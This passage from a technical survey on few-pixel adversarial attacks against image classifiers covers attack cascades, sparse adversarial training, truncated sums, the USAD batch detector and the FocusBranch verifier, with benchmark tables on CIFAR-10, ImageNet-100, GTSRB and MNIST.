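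The attacks complement one another. On a network trained against L1 attacks with the l1-APGD method, Sparse-RS alone leaves 25.0% of images correctly classified, the projected version of Sparse-PGD leaves 17.9%, and the cascade leaves 16.9%. But on the network trained with Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS accounts for nearly all of the cascade's successful attacks.

The cascade saves the most time on weak networks. The first attack fools an undefended CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, leaving almost no images for the other two. On the robust network in the table, the cascade took 148 minutes to process 1,000 images on one V100 graphics processor, about as long as its three attacks took separately. PGD0 alone took 750 minutes and CornerSearch took 604.

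The cascade's result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Sparse-RS was still improving when its 10,000 queries ran out, so a longer search would probably lower the 61.7% figure.

### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training against sparse attacks uses the contest that Mądry and colleagues described, with a pixel budget in place of the L∞ limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_0 \leq k} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

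An attack used in training must be fast because it runs on every batch of images. Sparse-RS achieves very little in 20 queries, so it is too slow for this, even though it is the strongest test of the finished network.

Zhong and Liu use 20 steps of Sparse-PGD per batch, with three changes:

- The attack picks one of its two gradients at random for each batch. Over many batches the network faces both versions, without the cost of running both each time.
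- The pixel budget is larger in training than in testing. For ImageNet-100, they trained with 1,200 pixels and tested with 200.
- The attack restarts its search for pixels only after the mask has stayed the same for ten iterations, instead of three. With just 20 steps, frequent restarts would leave too little time to exploit a promising mask.

They combine this attack with two training objectives. The plain version, sAT, trains on the attacked images. The other, sTRADES, uses TRADES, which trains on the clean images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions differ. The table compares these methods with others on CIFAR-10. Values are percentages, and ranges cover several networks.

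| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ attacks (four networks) | 84.6–92.4 | 5.3–6.7 |
| Against L2 attacks (four networks) | 89.8–95.2 | 4.9–14.1 |
| Against L1 attacks (two networks) | 76.2–80.7 | 16.8–16.9 |
| PGD0, plain | 77.5 | 2.4 |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 90.0 | 4.5 |
| sAT (Sparse-PGD, plain) | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES (Sparse-PGD with TRADES) | 89.8 | 61.7 |

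Much of the result comes from the training objective. With Sparse-PGD as the training attack, TRADES raises robust accuracy from 36.2% to 61.7%. But the objective can't make up for a weak training attack, since PGD0 with TRADES reaches only 4.5%. Compared with ordinary training, sTRADES lowers clean accuracy by about four percentage points, and computing 20 attack steps per batch makes training many times slower.

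On ImageNet-100, when an attack can change 200 pixels, an ordinary network's accuracy falls to 0.0%, a PGD0-trained network's to 1.8% and an sAT network's to 61.2%. These figures come from 500 images, so the 61.2% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The sAT network is also more accurate than the ordinary one on clean images (86.2% against 83.0%), but the difference is 16 images, which is weak evidence that the training improves clean accuracy.

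Accuracy was higher on road signs. On German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, a 600-pixel attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.3% and the sAT network's to 85.4%. Both networks classified at least 99.8% of clean signs correctly. The signs may be easier to protect because the networks already classify clean ones almost perfectly, but Zhong and Liu didn't test this explanation.

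### What dense training provides

Training against dense attacks gives some protection against sparse ones, mostly by forcing the attacker to change more pixels. When the attacker can change 15 pixels, networks trained against L∞ attacks have a robust accuracy of 11.3% to 13.0%, those trained against L2 attacks 13.8% to 25.5%, and those trained against L1 attacks 28.0% and 29.0%. Raising the budget to 20 pixels removes about 40% to 65% of this accuracy. An ordinary network has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at either budget.

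L1 training helps most. Zhong and Liu suggest that this is because the L1 norm is the closest convex substitute for the pixel count and L1 attacks tend to be fairly sparse. Shirian and colleagues found that L1 attacks can spread their changes widely with little loss of success, which helps explain why the protection is incomplete. L1 training also lowers accuracy on clean images, since both L1-trained networks in the table classify fewer of them correctly than the sTRADES network.

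Protection also depends on how the changed pixels are arranged. The sTRADES network, trained on scattered pixels, keeps 53.9% accuracy when the attacker may change one whole row and 26.7% when the attacker may change one 5-by-5-pixel patch. Networks trained on the matching shapes keep 77.3% and 55.9%, respectively. An ordinary network keeps 1.0% and 1.7%, so training on scattered pixels still helps against shapes it didn't include.

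Testing with only one attack can also overstate robustness to patches. An ImageNet-100 network trained with the patch attack LOAP kept 72.4% accuracy under LOAP with two patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Sparse-RS reduced this to 57.0%, and the gradient attack Sparse-PGD reduced it to 0.0%.

### Truncating extreme contributions

Another defence changes how the classifier adds up its inputs. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies the input values by weights and sums the products. A single changed pixel can produce a product large enough to dominate the sum. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, borrowed a remedy from robust statistics. They sort the products $w_i x_i$ from largest to smallest, discard the k largest and the k smallest, and add up the rest:

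$$\langle w, x \rangle_k = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k} s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the i-th product in sorted order and $d$ is the number of inputs. Suppose the products are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.4. Their ordinary sum is 0.4, and the truncated sum with k = 1 is 0.3. If an attacker changes one input so that its product rises from 0.1 to 50, the ordinary sum jumps to 50.3, but the truncated sum rises only to 0.7. Truncation discards the 50 instead of the 0.5, so 0.5 replaces 0.1 in the sum.

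Beliaev and colleagues prove that this approach is close to optimal in a simple setting with two classes, where each input value is the class average plus independent Gaussian noise. The largest budget that any classifier can tolerate at a given error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs $d$, and truncated linear classifiers reach nearly the same power. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks or to real images, whose neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

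The experiments on real images combined truncation at k = 10 with adversarial training, using Sparse-RS with 300 queries as the training attack. The table shows accuracy in percent when the attack could change up to 8 pixels. All four networks were adversarially trained, and the CIFAR networks use the VGG-19 design. The attack could set pixels to values far outside the valid range, which makes this test harsher than the others in this section.

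| Network | Clean | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, not truncated | 98.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.73 | 85.94 | 73.24 | 58.79 |
| CIFAR, not truncated | 87.68 | 52.92 | 40.23 | 26.36 |
| CIFAR, truncated | 87.27 | 70.70 | 61.33 | 53.13 |

Truncation doubled robust accuracy on CIFAR at 5,000 queries with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But robust accuracy kept falling as Sparse-RS received more queries, and the largest query limit tested was half of what Sparse-AutoAttack uses. On MNIST, the truncated network's robust accuracy fell by 14 percentage points between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, so its true robustness is probably well below 58.79%.

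Much of the benefit of truncation comes from blocking out-of-range pixel values. Beliaev and colleagues also used the Pointwise Attack, which adds random specks and then restores as many pixels as it can without undoing the misclassification. With out-of-range values allowed, the attack needed a median of 1 pixel to fool the ordinary MNIST network and 17 to fool the truncated one. With only valid values, the medians were 13 and 21. On CIFAR, the improvement remained large with valid values, from 3 pixels to 17.

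The defence adds little computation: for each unit in the first layer, the number of extra operations is proportional to the number of inputs, and later layers need none. Both attacks queried the truncated network, so they could adjust to its responses, but neither was designed to exploit truncation. Because truncation limits how much one pixel can contribute but doesn't remove moderate contributions, an attacker who knows the rule could look for moderate changes that stay just below the cut-off in many units at once.

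### Detecting attacked batches

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for signs of an attack. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test whole batches of incoming images, because a statistical difference is easier to establish for a group than for a single picture. Their method works as follows:

1. Keep a reference set of clean images and collect a batch of incoming ones, for example 50.
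2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the features, the values in its last layer before the output.
3. Compute a statistic that measures how much the features of the two sets differ.
4. Mix the two sets, divide them at random into new groups and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times.
5. Raise an alarm if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the values from the random divisions.

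If the incoming images are clean and come from the same source as the reference set, the original division is no different from a random one, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%, whichever statistic the detector uses.

Earlier detectors mostly compared the average features of the two sets of images. USAD compares two other properties, the first of which is how widely the features spread within each set. A similarity function gives 1 when two images have identical features and approaches 0 as their features move apart. The spread is 1 minus the average similarity between different images in a set. If that average is 0.60 for the clean images and 0.75 for the incoming ones, their spreads are 0.40 and 0.25, and the statistic is the squared difference, 0.0225.

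The second property is sensitivity to noise, which USAD measures by adding random noise to each image several times and recording how the features vary. Adversarial images often lie near a decision boundary, where small changes can affect the features more. A final step combines both measurements and gives less weight to information they share.

On CIFAR-10, USAD detected nearly every batch attacked with Sparse-PGD, at budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. As in the main experiments, every image in these batches was adversarial, but a real attacker could send one altered image among many ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues tested batches that mixed adversarial and ordinary images, using a dense attack with changes of up to 4/255. The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm for a batch of 50.

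| Adversarial images in the batch | USAD | Spread alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 77.8% |
| 0 | 3.8% | 6.0% |

With ten adversarial images, the spread alone detects attacks much better than the combination does. According to the analysis, when the share of adversarial images halves, equally reliable detection requires about four times as much data. USAD is therefore better suited to detecting a series of attacks than to stopping the first altered image.

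Zhou and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the detector and keeps its statistic small while fooling the classifier. The attack reduced USAD's detection rate from 100% to 81.8% with batches of 10, but the rate was still 99.8% with batches of 20. The spread alone detected only 18.6% of adapted batches of 10 and 61.4% of adapted batches of 50, which is why USAD includes the slower noise test. However, the adaptive attack was dense, so the result doesn't show that USAD would catch a few-pixel attack designed to evade it.

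Testing a batch of 50 images takes about 0.13 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 seconds on ImageNet. Computing the spread alone takes less than 0.02 seconds on either dataset. The defender needs access to the classifier's internal features and a reference set that resembles normal traffic, since harmless changes in the incoming images can also trigger the alarm. An alarm applies to the whole batch. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank its images by their contribution to the statistic, but the limit on false alarms doesn't apply to individual images.

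### Proving that no few-pixel change works

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A verifier is designed to rule this out by proving that no change to k pixels can alter the label the classifier gives a particular image. The proof has to cover every choice of k pixels and every value they could take. In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels.

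*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that avoids checking these choices of pixels one at a time. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus a rival's, and the label doesn't change as long as the margin is positive for every rival. The verifier computes a linear function that never exceeds the true margin on any image the attacker could produce. To find the function's lowest value, it calculates how far each pixel could lower the function, then subtracts the k largest reductions from the function's value on the original image, where k is the number of pixels the attacker may change. If the result is positive for every rival, the verifier has proved that the attacker can't change the label.

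For larger budgets, this estimate is usually too pessimistic, because one linear function has to cover every choice of pixels. FocusBranch then splits the problem into smaller cases. Each case is defined by a set of pixels $S$ and a level $l$, and allows at most $k - l$ changed pixels outside $S$.

Suppose the budget is two pixels and the linear estimate of the margin starts at 5. Five pixels, A to E, can lower it by at most 3, 2.5, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The worst pair, A and B, lowers it by 5.5, so the first attempt at a proof fails. FocusBranch can then consider the case in which C and at most one other pixel may change. The largest reduction is 1.8 + 3 = 4.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2 and proves every pair containing C safe. The same step proves all pairs containing D or E safe, leaving only A and B to check.

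Each step of this branching adds one pixel to $S$ and raises the level. FocusBranch can also start with large sets and divide them into overlapping smaller ones. To cover every pair from A, B, C and D, for example, it can use the three sets ABC, ABD and BCD instead of checking six pairs. It computes a new linear function for each case, and smaller cases give tighter estimates. Before starting, it samples cases of different sizes to predict which way of splitting will be fastest. If a case specifies all k pixels and still can't be proved safe, an exact solver either completes the proof or finds an adversarial example.

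Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. They first discarded images for which an attack had already succeeded within the budget. For the greyscale images, this attack was σ-zero. The table shows how many of the remaining cases FocusBranch proved, totalled over all the networks tested at each budget.

| Pixel budget | Cases without a known attack | Proved robust | Share |
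|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. One fully connected MNIST network classified all 100 test images correctly. When up to five pixels could be changed, known attacks fooled it on 43 of them, and FocusBranch proved 52 safe, so its robust accuracy on these images is between 52% and 57%. With up to three pixels, attacks fooled it on 10 images and FocusBranch proved the other 90 safe, so its robust accuracy is exactly 90%.

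At five pixels, the strongest earlier verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, proved 375 of the 740 cases that FocusBranch attempted. Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from processing many cases at once on graphics processors, which the older verifier can't do. On fully connected networks, the new ways of splitting the problem also helped. On one such network, FocusBranch proved 61 cases, compared with 49 when it only added pixels one at a time and 56 when it only divided large sets.

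A proof holds against every attacker who stays within the budget, including one who knows the network and the verifier, provided the exact solver is correct. It applies only to the image tested and doesn't make the network more robust. Randomised ablation instead provides guarantees by changing the classifier. It hides parts of the image in different ways and takes a majority vote over the network's predictions, but Beliaev and colleagues note that this requires thousands of copies of each image.

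The main drawback of FocusBranch is the amount of computation it needs. At five pixels, successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, using a server with four H100 GPUs. Proofs for the largest network, which had 34,688 units, took about 13 minutes each, even with only three pixels allowed to change. Deng and colleagues also tested ten CIFAR-10 images at three pixels on a network of 4,852 units. The network classified nine correctly, known attacks succeeded on four of those, and FocusBranch proved four of the remaining five safe.
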